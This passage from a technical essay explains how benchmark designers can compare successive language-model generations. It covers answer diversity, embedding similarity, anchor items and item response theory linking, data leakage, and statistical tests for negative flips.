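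Claude's surprisal fell from 2.29 bits for Claude 3 Haiku to 1.00 for Opus 4.5, then rose in the fifth generation to 1.67 for Opus 5 and 1.98 for Sonnet 5.5. The rise was uneven, with Sonnet 5 at only 1.19 and Opus 5.5 at only 1.35. Surprisal in GPT models also rose and then fell, from 1.28 for GPT-5.5 to 1.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol and back to 1.37 for GPT-6 Sol. A comparison of only two of these three GPT models could show a trend in either direction, depending on the pair.

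Claude's reversal is also weak evidence of a wider range. The census reports the number of different answers as a percentage of the number of runs. With eight runs per category, the minimum is 12.5%, because eight identical answers count as one. From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, surprisal rose by 0.46 bits, but the percentage of different answers rose only from 17% to 20%, or from about 1.4 different answers per category to 1.6. Fable 5, another fifth-generation Claude model, had a surprisal of 1.76 bits and named gouda as its cheese all eight times. These models seem to have different favourites from their predecessors without having a much wider range.

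DeepSeek's V3.2, by contrast, had a wider range than its predecessor. V3-0324 gave eight identical answers in 35 of the 96 categories, and V3.2 did so in 7. Both models descend from the same base, so the difference comes from later training. A developer can therefore widen a model's range without a new base model.

### Reasoning and temperature settings

Some of these differences may come from default settings. Parikh tested each model in its default reasoning mode, then retested the 25 models that let users turn reasoning off. Average surprisal was 1.54 bits by default and 2.10 bits without reasoning, and 22 of the 25 models gave more conventional answers by default. This 0.56-bit gap is larger than the change from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, so a new generation could appear more conventional just because its developer turned reasoning on by default.

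*Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) found a similar effect in longer text. A Gemini Flash model wrote the next turn of a conversation 50 times, and its attempts scored 0.82 with reasoning and 0.71 without on a measure of shared word sequences, where 1 means identical texts.

Temperature is harder to check because some services ignore the requested value. Parikh requested a temperature of 1 in the main test and 0 in a second one. A temperature of 0 should make answers nearly identical, but for 47 of the 105 models, the answers varied as much as they did at 1. These included every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 on. For these 47 models, the second test therefore can't show whether conventional answers come from training or from the way developers run the models.

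The setting did sharply reduce surprisal for many of the models with the most unusual answers. For WizardLM-2, an older open model, it fell from 3.04 to 0.94 bits. Its most likely answers were very conventional, and its high score came from random variation around them. A designer can distinguish such variation from unusual typical answers by scoring only each model's most frequent answer in every category. On that score, Fable 5 was still well above Sonnet 5 (1.81 bits against 1.08), and WizardLM-2 dropped to 1.95.

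### Distance between longer answers

Two stories or slogans are rarely identical, so a program can't count different answers by matching words. Researchers usually turn to embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. They treat each list as a direction in space and take the cosine of the angle between two directions. The resulting similarity is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles, and the distance is

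distance = 1 − similarity.

Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) applied this measure in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* to 68 models from 12 providers, released between March 2023 and July 2026. Each model answered ten prompts from the Alternate Uses Task, a creativity test that asks for original uses of an everyday object, and the 100 open-ended requests from real users in Infinity-Chat100. The team sorted the models into nine successive release periods. Within each period, they measured the distance between answers that different providers' models gave to the same prompt.

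On the Alternate Uses Task, the average distance fell from about 0.50 in the first period to below 0.40 in the last. On the real requests, it fell less, from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. To check whether a few large providers were responsible for the decline, the team recalculated the trend 1,000 times, each time using one randomly chosen model per provider in each period. The distance declined every time on both sets of prompts.

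The recalculations varied the models but not the prompts, so they don't show whether ten other objects would have produced the same drop. Patel and colleagues also took only one answer per prompt and used a single embedding model. For the Alternate Uses Task, they embedded each list of uses as one text, so two lists for a brick may have similar embeddings because both are about bricks, even if they have no use in common. Changes in style could also bring the embeddings closer. *Beyond "AI Language"* (2026) reports, for example, that earlier models wrote shorter answers with longer sentences. The large decline therefore comes from the narrower and less certain test.

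### One model's range and similarity between models

Even if the decline is real, it doesn't show that any single model's range has shrunk. For example, one provider's model might always answer "oak" and another's always "birch", so their answers never match. If each provider's next model answers "oak" half the time and "birch" half the time, the two match in 50% of comparisons. The models have become more alike, but each has gone from one answer to two. Patel and colleagues collected one answer per prompt from each model, so they could not have distinguished this case from one in which both models had narrowed.

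The range of a single model's answers matters to someone who asks one assistant for ten ideas, while the differences between models matter to someone who consults three assistants for a second opinion. A benchmark designer comparing two generations therefore needs repeated answers from each model and must report similarity within a model separately from similarity between models.

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) measured how similar a model's answers to the same request are to each other and to other models' answers. It collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 real requests. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Between different models, the average similarity was 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same nine-word motto for a social media page. For comparison, answers to unrelated requests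 had similarities of 0.1 to 0.2.

### Whether high similarity means few ideas

That comparison exaggerates the results, because any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reanalysed the data with a stricter comparison. They identified pairs of answers that respond to the same request with different ideas, such as one metaphor comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief.

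The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20–32% of them were above 0.8, depending on how the team identified different ideas. A similarity of 0.8 therefore doesn't prove that two answers express the same idea. But in the original study, 61% of pairs were above 0.8 even with a setting intended to increase variety. That is two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas, so the shared request doesn't explain all of the sameness. In the current version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues accept part of the criticism and describe the unrelated answers as "not a matched baseline".

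The two teams also disagree about metaphors for time. Jiang and colleagues saw two main groups in a plot of the embeddings, one about rivers and one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each of 750 new answers compared time to, and found a river in 80.5% of them, along with a long list of rarer images. This is a different picture but not a much more varied one, since the effective number of images was only 1.86 among answers with a single metaphor. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tested, so this example exaggerates how little the answers vary overall.

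Embedding measures can also show a wider range of answers when mostly the wording has changed. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, a measure of how many directions the embeddings spread in more than tripled, from 13.8 to 44.8. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that could be due to chance. A benchmark designer can check for this problem by having people group a sample of answers by idea and comparing those groups with the embedding distances.

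### Human answers in thirteen languages

Schaeffer and colleagues had no reliable set of human answers, so they couldn't tell whether models repeat themselves more than people do. Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, found a dataset with about three human answers to each of 390 open-ended prompts in 13 languages. They gave the same prompts to 23 open models, 50 times each.

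| Two answers to the same prompt from | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| The same model | 0.857 |
| Two different models | 0.750 |
| Two different people | 0.657 |

The fairest comparison is between two models and two people, because nobody asked one person the same question 50 times. The gap between these pairs is 0.093, less than half the gap between people and a single model. It still shows that the shared request explains only part of the similarity. The first two figures also suggest that a user gets more variety by switching to another model than by asking the same one again.

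The models' answers were about four times as long as the human ones, which could distort the comparison. Davey and colleagues therefore also counted shared four-character sequences in only the first 500 characters of each answer. The overlap was 0.268 within one model and 0.130 between people, almost the same as for the full texts. Using two other embedding models, they also found the gap between people and a single model in all 13 languages. The gap therefore appears with all of these measures, although its size varies.

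The study also found that very small Gemma models appeared unusually varied in Japanese and Basque because they wrote incoherent text. If a successor wrote proper Basque, its answers would be more similar to one another, and an embedding measure would record this improvement as a loss of variety. Even among models that wrote in the right language, those that translated into it better gave less varied answers, so incoherent text isn't the whole explanation. Benchmark designers should still remove unusable answers before comparing two generations, and report how many there were.

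### When less variety is a loss

Even among usable answers, concentration is sometimes an improvement. If a new model stops suggesting unsafe remedies for a burn and always recommends cool running water, the entropy of its answers falls and its users are better off. Concentration is a loss if the missing answers were as good as the remaining ones and would have been useful to someone.

An average measure of variety can't show which answers have gone missing. *Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026) compared base and post-trained models from eight open families. The researchers asked the models for the best or most promising response to climate change, using 64 wordings 50 times each, and sorted the replies into 48 topics. They also measured variety as the average embedding distance between all keywords in the replies, including repeats.

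Variety fell after post-training, and the topics show how. Renewable energy became much more common, while alternative economic systems, social and political approaches, and nuclear power became rarer. In large post-trained models, the odds of a reply mentioning renewable energy were about 45 times those in the smaller base models. (An increase in odds is not the same as an increase in probability. Odds 45 times higher would raise a 20% chance to about 92%.)

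Recent commercial models mentioned nuclear power again but mentioned economic and political change even less. A single score for variety would not show both shifts. Whether the overall change is a loss is a matter of judgement. Renewable energy is a defensible answer to a prompt that asks for the best solution in one sentence, but concentrating on it would be harder to defend if the prompt asked for a list of all the main options.

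Human ratings can help distinguish a model that has lost variety from one that has become better at selecting good answers. Automatic raters may not be a good substitute. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and found that automatic scores agreed less well with people when the answers were of similar quality. Some drop in agreement is inevitable because the differences are smaller. But if a developer trains a model with scores that favor some answers over equally good ones, the model may stop giving the answers that scored lower.

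The effect of a narrower range also depends on how people use the model. A baker who needs one good name loses nothing if the model suggests the same one every time, but if a thousand bakers ask, they all get that name. Asking for something unusual may not help much. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, they gave 12 different answers instead of 4, but 44% of the answers were durian.

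The most useful figure for a benchmark is the number of different acceptable answers. Suppose an old and a new model each suggest a bakery name 50 times. The old model produces 30 different names, and raters who don't know which model wrote them accept 12. The new model produces only 15 different names. If the raters also accept 12 of these, the new model has dropped only bad names. If they accept 6, it has lost half of its useful range, even if those 6 are excellent.

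## Keeping scores comparable between generations

Two models are easy to compare when both can take the same test on the same day, but a lineage may span several years. In that time, test questions leak into training text, the test becomes too easy for newer models, and developers withdraw older ones. A benchmark designer has to update the test while keeping the latest scores comparable with the earliest.

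### Frozen items and replaced items

If every generation answers the same questions, a change in score can't come from a change in the questions. *The Moving Target* tested three successive generations each of the open models Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma this way. On five trustworthiness benchmarks, scores changed between generations by much more than chance would produce. The main measure was the average size of the changes, regardless of direction, so the result shows that an old score doesn't carry over to a successor, but not that successors were worse.

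Frozen items become less useful over time, however. Later models may train on published questions and recall the answers instead of working them out, and items that once separated good models from bad ones become too easy for all of them. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023) predicted that even carefully written benchmarks would have ever shorter useful lives, because each new model trains on more recent text, and that private test sets would help only for a while.

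Replacing the questions avoids both problems but changes the test. If the old model scored 70% last year and its successor scores 66% on this year's questions, the successor may be worse or the questions may be harder. Researchers who track people's abilities over time have the same difficulty, because people remember questions and reach the maximum score. These researchers replace most of the questions but keep some as anchor items, which put scores from different years on a common scale (*Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, 2025).

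### Anchors, rotation and reruns

Suppose a designer has 1,000 items, half of them rare and half matched common ones. The designer sets aside 300 as unpublished anchors that every model generation answers. The anchors need the same mix of rare and common items as the whole test, or they can't show whether rare items in particular have become harder.

Each year the designer replaces half of the other 700 items with new ones from the same sources, chosen by the same rule, so that each item stays in the test for two editions. The designer can publish retired items so that outsiders can check the answer key. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025) describes a program that generates questions at a chosen difficulty, which could make replacement easier. But a question can be difficult without being rare, so a person would still have to check that the new questions are as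 rare as the old ones.

When a new model comes out, the designer reruns the old one alongside it. If the old model scored 70% on the anchors last year and clearly less this year, either the test procedure has changed or the company has altered the old model. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) used the answers of 192 models to more than 5,000 safety questions partly to detect when a model had changed without notice.

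Testing a commercial model on private anchor questions gives its developer a copy of them. The designer can withhold the correct answers, but someone may still be able to work them out from the questions and train on them. A private anchor set therefore also has a limited life, and the designer needs a replacement before it ends.

### Models that will be withdrawn

A designer can keep a copy of an open model and rerun it for as long as suitable hardware exists, but after a developer withdraws a commercial model, only its recorded answers remain. Before the withdrawal, the designer should run the model many times on every current item and save the full replies, the exact model name, the date and all the settings. The designer needs the full replies, not just a list of right and wrong results, because they may later have to rescore the model after correcting an answer key or finding that the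 scoring program misread some replies.

A model can't answer new questions once it has been withdrawn, so before then it should also answer a sealed reserve of perhaps 200 items. If the anchor items leak two years later, the designer can give the reserve to the newest model and compare its answers with the saved ones. Without the reserve, the designer would have to compare the two models indirectly, using a third model that answered both the old anchors and their replacements, which adds a second source of error.

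Researchers have begun to share such records. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) is a common format and public repository for evaluation results, including those of 69 models on the 198 science questions of GPQA Diamond. A public repository suits retired items. While anchor items are still in use, models' replies to them have to stay private along with the items themselves, because replies often repeat the question.

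### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

To use anchors when the rest of the test changes, a designer needs a way to separate how good a model is from how hard its questions were. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, does this with the formula

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))).

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty, and *a* is the item's discrimination, which is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of success. If its ability is one unit above the difficulty, the chance is 73% when *a* is 1 and 88% when *a* is 2. A common simplification sets *a* to 1 for every item.

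A computer program estimates these numbers together from a table of which models answered which items correctly. An item that weak models often pass gets a low difficulty estimate, and a model that passes difficult items gets a high ability estimate.

The formula is easier to use in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A 50% chance has log-odds of 0, a 90% chance has log-odds of ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20, and the formula becomes

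log-odds = *a*(*θ* − *b*).

### Linking two editions

An ability scale has no natural zero, so a designer might set the average difficulty of each edition to zero. An old model might then have an ability of 1.5 on the first edition, and its successor 1.2 on the second. On items of average difficulty with *a* = 1, the old model would be expected to answer 82% correctly and its successor 77%, which looks like a decline. Three anchor items appear in both editions.

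| Anchor | Difficulty in first edition | Difficulty in second edition | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.0 | −1.6 | −0.6 |
| B | 0.2 | −0.5 | −0.7 |
| C | 1.1 | 0.6 | −0.5 |

The anchors haven't changed, so they seem easier in the second edition only because the items around them are harder. Their average shift is −0.6, so the designer adds 0.6 to every number from the second edition. This puts the new model's ability at 1.8 on the old scale, above its predecessor's 1.5. The new model would have scored about 86% on average items from the first edition, so the apparent decline came from harder questions.

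One bad anchor can distort the link. If a fourth anchor leaked and its difficulty fell from 0.5 to −2.5, the average shift would be −1.2, and the new model would seem to have an ability of 2.4. The median shift would barely change, at −0.65. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) removes suspect anchors before linking and then fits the rest together. It notes that individual anchors may drift a little as long as the set as a whole stays stable.

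Designers can also link editions through models tested on both. METR, a research organisation, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, and has published two editions of this measure. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) compared the seven models with results on both. When one model's task length was double another's on the first edition, the ratio on the second was about 2.3, with a 95% interval of 2.0 to 2.6. The apparent rate of progress therefore depends partly on which edition is used.

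Linking two tests through shared models doesn't guarantee that they measure the same thing. The same paper linked MMLU to its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, through six models, but warns that MMLU-Pro has different questions, offers more answer options and requires more reasoning. It recommends choosing the shared models or items in advance, from several model families and across the whole range of scores. For a benchmark on narrowing, the shared items should also include both rare and common inputs.

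### Why one ability number hides narrowing

If *a* is positive, a higher ability raises the predicted chance of success on every item. For example, if *a* = 1 and a model's ability rises from 1.0 to 1.5, its predicted score rises from 88% to 92% on an easy common item (*b* = −1) and from 27% to 38% on a hard rare one (*b* = 2). If the real score on rare items drops to 20% while most of the test improves, the estimated ability still rises, the predicted score on rare items rises with it, and the drop counts as noise.

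If newer models are better at most items but worse at some rare ones, the estimation gives those rare items a low or negative discrimination, which can make evidence of narrowing look like a fault in the test. In ordinary test development, a designer might delete such items as ambiguous or wrongly keyed. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) notes that a flat curve, the sign of low discrimination, implies that even some high-ability models failed the item. Before deleting such an item, a designer should check whether the models that failed it belong to a later generation.

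Adaptive tests can make the problem worse. They save money by giving each model the items that would reveal most about its ability, as in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025). Items with low discrimination reveal little about general ability, so an adaptive test rarely selects them and may never include the questions on which a new generation has declined.

### Checking whether rare items became harder

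Differential item functioning means that two groups of equal ability have different chances of passing the same item. Test developers look for it to find unfair questions. A mathematics problem about cricket, for example, might be harder for students who have never seen the game than for equally able students who have. Benchmark developers can similarly check whether rare items became harder for the new model than its overall ability predicts.

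Suppose the old model passes 90% of common items and 50% of rare ones, and the new model passes 95% and 60%. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the items within each group are equally hard and that *a* is the same for all of them.

1. The designer measures the change in ability on the common items only. Their log-odds rise from 2.20 to 2.94, a gain of 0.75.
2. The old model's log-odds on rare items were 0, so the prediction for the new model is 0.75, or 68%.
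3. The actual score is 60%, which is 8 points below the prediction.

The new model is better at rare items than the old one, but by less than its improvement on common items predicts. This is relative narrowing on the log-odds scale. If the rare score had fallen below 50%, the narrowing would have been absolute and visible without any calculation.

The shortfall depends on the assumption about *a*. If rare items have half the discrimination of common ones, the predicted gain is 0.37, the predicted score is 59%, and the new model does slightly better than expected. Two models aren't enough to settle this, so a designer has to estimate the discrimination of both groups from many other models. Ability is measured on the common items alone because a decline on the rare items would otherwise lower the ability estimate, and with it the predicted score, hiding part of the decline.

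Researchers usually apply the method to single items and large groups of models. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) examined HarmBench, a test of whether models refuse dangerous requests, by comparing 21 OpenAI models with 11 from Anthropic after matching them on ability. No other named developer had enough models for a stable comparison. One generation of one lineage usually contains far fewer models than either of these groups, so a designer comparing generations will often have to test a group of rare items together.

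A translated item may be harder or easier than the original, which would make it a poor anchor between languages. Checking for this takes a lot of data. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) used 568,900 answers that about 100 open models gave on two translated benchmarks.

Another remedy is to give each model several abilities. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) describes this version of the theory, which replaces the single *θ* with a list of numbers. If one ability covers common inputs and another covers rare ones, the first can rise while the second falls. But the designer has to decide in advance which items depend on which ability, because abilities inferred from the data may separate mathematics from history rather than common inputs from rare ones.

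### When the scale reverses the finding

The same scores look different in percentage points.

| | Old model | New model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common items passed | 90% | 95% | +5 points |
| Rare items passed | 50% | 60% | +10 points |
| Gap in points | 40 | 35 | −5 |
| Common items, log-odds | 2.20 | 2.94 | +0.75 |
| Rare items, log-odds | 0.00 | 0.41 | +0.41 |
| Gap in log-odds | 2.20 | 2.54 | +0.34 |

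The new model's accuracy rose from 90% to 95% on common items and from 50% to 60% on rare ones. The gap between common and rare items shrank in percentage points but grew in log-odds, because log-odds give more weight to changes near 100%. The new model makes half as many errors as the old one on common items, but four-fifths as many on rare items, so its gain in log-odds is larger on common items.

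Percentage points and log-odds are both valid scales. Points describe the benefit to users, who get ten more correct answers from the new model per 100 rare questions but only five more per 100 common ones. Log-odds are better for comparing progress when one score is close to its maximum, because a model at 95% can't gain ten points. But log-odds are also a convention, and a curve with another shape might fit the same answers about as well.

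A designer should choose the main scale before seeing the results and report the results on both scales. If the two scales lead to different conclusions, as they do here, the data don't support a general claim that the new model has narrowed.

### Ceilings and floors

Items that nearly every model passes, or nearly every model fails, provide little information, whatever scale the scores use. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) measures how informative an item is as 4*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of models that pass it. The value is 1 for an item that half of the models pass, 0.36 at 90% and 0.08 at 98%.

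A floor effect can hide absolute narrowing. If the old model correctly answers 2% of a set of obscure questions, a successor that has lost all of this knowledge scores only 2 points lower. A ceiling on common items stops their score from rising, which makes the gap between common and rare items appear to close.

Ceiling effects are widespread. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found many saturated items across 11 benchmarks. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026), 67 of 77 models scored above 0.95 on the Anthropic Red Team benchmark. Their ability estimates still ranged from 1.19 to 6.06, so item response theory can recover some differences that an average hides. The largest estimates need caution, though, because large gaps in ability can reflect very small differences in pass rate. On an item with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, abilities of 5 and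 6 correspond to pass rates of 99.3% and 99.8%, a difference of about four answers in 1,000.

The best solution is to include items of many difficulties. No single set can cover a long lineage, because items that challenged its first model will be too easy for its latest. A designer can add harder anchor items before the old ones become too easy, so that at least one generation has useful scores on both sets. The designer should use models outside the comparison to choose the difficulty, because choosing items that the compared models failed would bring back selection bias.

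### When the estimates themselves fail

School tests typically have thousands of test-takers and dozens of questions, while AI benchmarks often have dozens of models and thousands of questions. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, simulated results under 18,000 conditions, using item difficulties and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks. Simulating the results let them check how well four estimation methods recovered the known true values. The classical methods sometimes couldn't handle large benchmarks. The faster ones could, but they gave unreliable item estimates and rankings when there were few models or their abilities didn't follow a bell curve.

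Models in a real benchmark often fall into clusters, such as small open models and commercial flagships, so the second problem is likely to be common. Estimates of item difficulty can also diverge towards infinity when almost every model passes or fails an item, and *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* warns that this is more likely with small groups of models. Very rare items are most at risk because most models fail them.

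The choice of software also matters. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) tested several programs on artificial data. The widely used mirt returned no estimates for 2,000 or 5,000 items, and py-irt, which *Every Eval Ever* used for its analysis, was substantially less accurate than the others.

The formula also assumes that items are independent once ability is known. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) warns that some AI benchmarks violate this assumption. For example, ten variants of one question carry less information than ten separate questions.

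A designer with five models from one lineage shouldn't estimate hundreds of item difficulties from them alone. Taking the estimates from dozens of models by many developers is safer, as is comparing pass rates on identical items without estimating difficulties. Before trusting a program's output, the designer can simulate a lineage with a known loss on rare items and check whether the program detects it.

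### How leaked edge cases hide a decline

Leaks inflate scores more on rare items than on common ones, because models fail more of the rare items to begin with. Suppose a new model's real pass rate is 90% on common items and 45% on rare ones, and it has memorised the answers to 40% of each set. Its score rises by 4 points on common items, to 94%, and by 22 points on rare ones, to 67%.

If the old model passed 60% of the rare items and had seen none of them, the published benchmark shows a 7-point gain even though performance on rare items fell by 15 points. A fresh set of rare items from the same sources reveals the drop.

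| Rare items | Old model | New model | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published set, 40% leaked to the new model | 60% | 67% | +7 points |
| Fresh private set | 60% | 45% | −15 points |

The old model's equal scores show that the two sets are equally hard, at least for that model. Without them, the new model's lower score on the fresh set might just mean the fresh items were harder. This is another reason to keep old models running.

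If common anchor items leak into the training data, a model can appear to have narrowed when it hasn't. As with effective robustness, the leak makes the predicted score too high, so an ordinary score on rare items looks like a shortfall.

Individual items sometimes show signs of a leak. One sign is that an item suddenly becomes much easier for a new generation than that generation's ability predicts. Zhou and colleagues also treat an unusually high guessing rate, the estimated chance that even a very weak model passes an item, as a possible sign of contamination. The guessing rate should be about 25% for a question with four options and close to zero for most open questions. Neither sign is proof, since an item may become easier because developers fixed a specific weakness, and poorly written options can raise the guessing rate by giving away the answer.

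### LLMEval-Fair

*LLMEval-Fair* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest attempt to track models over time using changing private questions. The team collected about 78,000 questions from Chinese university examinations and rewrote them into a bank of nearly 229,000. Each model receives 1,000 questions drawn from the bank, and GPT-4o marks each answer from 0 to 3. The team followed nearly 60 models from June 2023 to December 2025.

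Because the questions change, the team divides each model's score by that of a strong reference model on the same questions. This only partly corrects for differences in difficulty. Suppose the reference model scores 90% and another model 45%, a ratio of 50%. If harder questions brought the reference model down to 50%, item response theory with equal discrimination would predict about 8% for the other model, a ratio of 17%, although neither model has changed. Large random draws from one bank should be similar enough in difficulty to avoid such an extreme case. Replacing the bank would require anchors.

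The team tested for leaks by removing part of a question and asking the model to fill the gap, with 1,000 questions per benchmark and three attempts each. The table gives the number of successful completions on two public benchmarks and the private bank.

| Model | Private bank | AGIEval, Chinese | C-Eval | AGIEval, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 179 | 248 | 224 | 179 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80 | 153 | 136 | 97 |
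| Doubao-1.5 | 76 | 105 | 117 | 66 |
| o3-mini | 75 | 74 | 45 | 58 |
| GPT-4o | 48 | 86 | 62 | 54 |
| Qwen3-32B | 36 | 77 | 72 | 55 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the public benchmarks have leaked badly and the private bank hasn't. The Chinese benchmarks, the closest comparison for a bank of Chinese questions, partly support this, averaging 124 and 109 completions against the private bank's 82. But the English part of AGIEval averaged only 85, and o3-mini completed more private questions than C-Eval ones. Some completions are probably good guesses, and some of the original exam questions may have been online already.

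The table compares benchmarks rather than dates, so it doesn't show that leakage grew over time. The link between leakage and distorted rankings is also weak. Zhang and colleagues report that the two models C-Eval most overrated, Claude Sonnet 4 and Doubao-1.5-Pro, also completed the most questions. But in their data, DeepSeek-V3 completed more C-Eval questions than Doubao, and C-Eval ranked it two places lower than the private bank did.

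One successor scored lower on the bank than its predecessor. DeepSeek-V3 scored 90.4 and the later V3.2 scored 86.4, with lower marks in nine of ten subjects. Literature fell the most, from 8.6 to 7.4 out of 10. The team suggests that V3.2 may have improved in some subjects at the expense of others. They also suggest that it lost marks for burying correct answers in long explanations, so part of the drop may be due to style.

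Scores for the best models levelled off at around 90. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to limits in how current models store knowledge, but wrong answer keys or strict marking could produce the same ceiling. Checking the questions that all the best models fail would help distinguish these explanations.

The team has since published the whole bank for others to use. Developers can now train on it, so a high score from a later model will be harder to interpret. Anyone who wants to continue the series needs new private questions and has to run them on some of the original models before those models become unavailable.

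## Separating real changes on single items from chance

Once two generations have answered the same items, a designer can check each item for a loss. Some results will change from right to wrong even if the model hasn't changed, because its answers are partly random. The designer has to know how many such changes to expect by chance, and how many items and attempts are needed to detect a real loss.

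### Negative flips

A negative flip is an item that the old model answered correctly and the new model answers wrongly. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, defined the negative flip rate as the number of negative flips divided by the total number of items. They compared two copies of an image classifier whose training differed only in the random starting point. Both copies were 78.3% accurate, but they differed on 10.4% of the images. If each copy alone was right on half of those images, replacing one copy with the other would produce a negative flip rate of 5.2% without changing the accuracy.

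Later papers divide by other totals. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (Cai, Mansimov and colleagues, 2022) divided the rate by the new model's error rate, which gives the share of the new model's errors that its predecessor didn't make. When a program that analyses sentence structure was retrained with a different random seed, this share was already between 10% and 20%. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) used as its total only the items that the old model got right.

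The choice of denominator makes a large difference. Suppose an old model gets 800 of 1,000 items right, its successor gets 850 right, and 60 items are negative flips. Those flips are 6% of all items, 7.5% of the old model's successes and 40% of the new model's errors.

### Flips without any change

All three rates have the same flaw when a model answers partly at random. If a model passes an item with probability *p*, the chance that it passes on the first try and fails on the second is *p*(1 − *p*). The expected negative flip rate between a model and itself is therefore the average of *p*(1 − *p*) over all items.

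| Pass probabilities in the test | Average score | Expected negative flip rate | Share of second-run errors that are negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 on every item | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 0.9 on every item | 90% | 9% | 90% |
| 0.9 on half, 0.1 on half | 50% | 9% | 18% |
| 1 on half, 0 on half | 50% | 0% | 0% |

Dividing by the new model's errors can make the problem worse. In the second row, 90% of the second run's errors look like damage from an update, although there was no update.

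Setting the temperature to 0 reduces these flips but doesn't eliminate them. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, ran Llama 3.1 8B twice with the same command, and 1.3% of items changed from right to wrong or the reverse. Switching the hardware or the serving software flipped between 2.4% and 2.8% of items. Rounding causes these flips, because computers get slightly different results when they add the same numbers in a different order.

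A designer can estimate how many negative flips are due to chance by running the old model twice. If the rate is 9% between its two runs and 10% between the old model and its successor, nearly all of the 10% is chance.

### Comparing the two directions

Chance produces flips in both directions, so a useful test compares the number of negative flips with the number of positive ones, where the new model corrects an old error. McNemar's test, published in 1947, uses only the items that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If the models are equally good, each of these items is as likely to be a negative flip as a positive one.

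Suppose 71 of 470 items flip, 47 of them from right to wrong. A fair coin would land heads at least 47 times in 71 tosses less than 1% of the time, so the new model's average has probably fallen. If the 71 flips had split 36 to 35, there would be no sign of a lower average, but the test couldn't rule out real improvements on some items and real declines on others.

To plan a test, a designer can estimate the number of items needed as

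items = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *f* ÷ *d*²,

where *f* is the share of items that flip in either direction and *d* is the drop in the average. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the drop if it is real. For a fall from 80% to 75% with 15% of items flipping, the answer is about 470. A one-sided test, which looks only for losses, needs about 370.

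If each model answered a separate set of questions, detecting the same drop would take about 1,090 items per model. Pairing requires fewer items because the two models tend to pass and fail the same ones. If their results were unrelated, about 35% of the items would flip and pairing would not reduce the number needed. Smaller drops require many more items. For example, detecting a 2-point drop with 15% of items flipping takes about 2,900 paired items.

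For a benchmark on narrowing, all 470 items have to be edge cases, since common items add no information about losses on rare ones. Showing that scores fell 5 points more on rare items than on common ones takes even more items, because the difference includes the noise of both groups. If 15% of the items flip in each group, this comparison needs about 940 of each kind.

These figures assume that the items are independent. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the example of DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage. Accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error, a measure of the uncertainty in the average. A designer with ten variants of each item should therefore calculate the uncertainty by treating each item's variants as one group.

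A small test with no failures can also be falsely reassuring. If the true failure rate is *r*, the chance of no failures in *n* items is (1 − *r*)^*n*, which stays above 5% until *r* reaches about 3/*n*. A model that passes 100 rare items could still fail about 3% of such items, and it would have to pass 300 without a failure to lower that limit to 1%.

### What repeated attempts add

In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) divides the noise in a test score into two parts. Prediction noise comes from a model answering the same question differently on repeated attempts. For items scored right or wrong, its variance is the average of *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the model's probability of answering an item correctly. Data noise comes from which questions happened to be chosen for the test. Repeated attempts reduce only prediction noise, but Wang found, across many benchmarks and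 pairs of models, that this was usually the larger part when two models were compared question by question.

The table shows how much this can help on HumanEval, which has 164 programming tasks. It gives the smallest statistically significant difference between two typical models that each score around 50%.

| Method | Difference needed (points) |
|---|---|
| One attempt, unpaired | 11 |
| Averaged attempts, unpaired | 8 |
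| One attempt, paired | 8 |
| Averaged attempts, paired | 2–4 |

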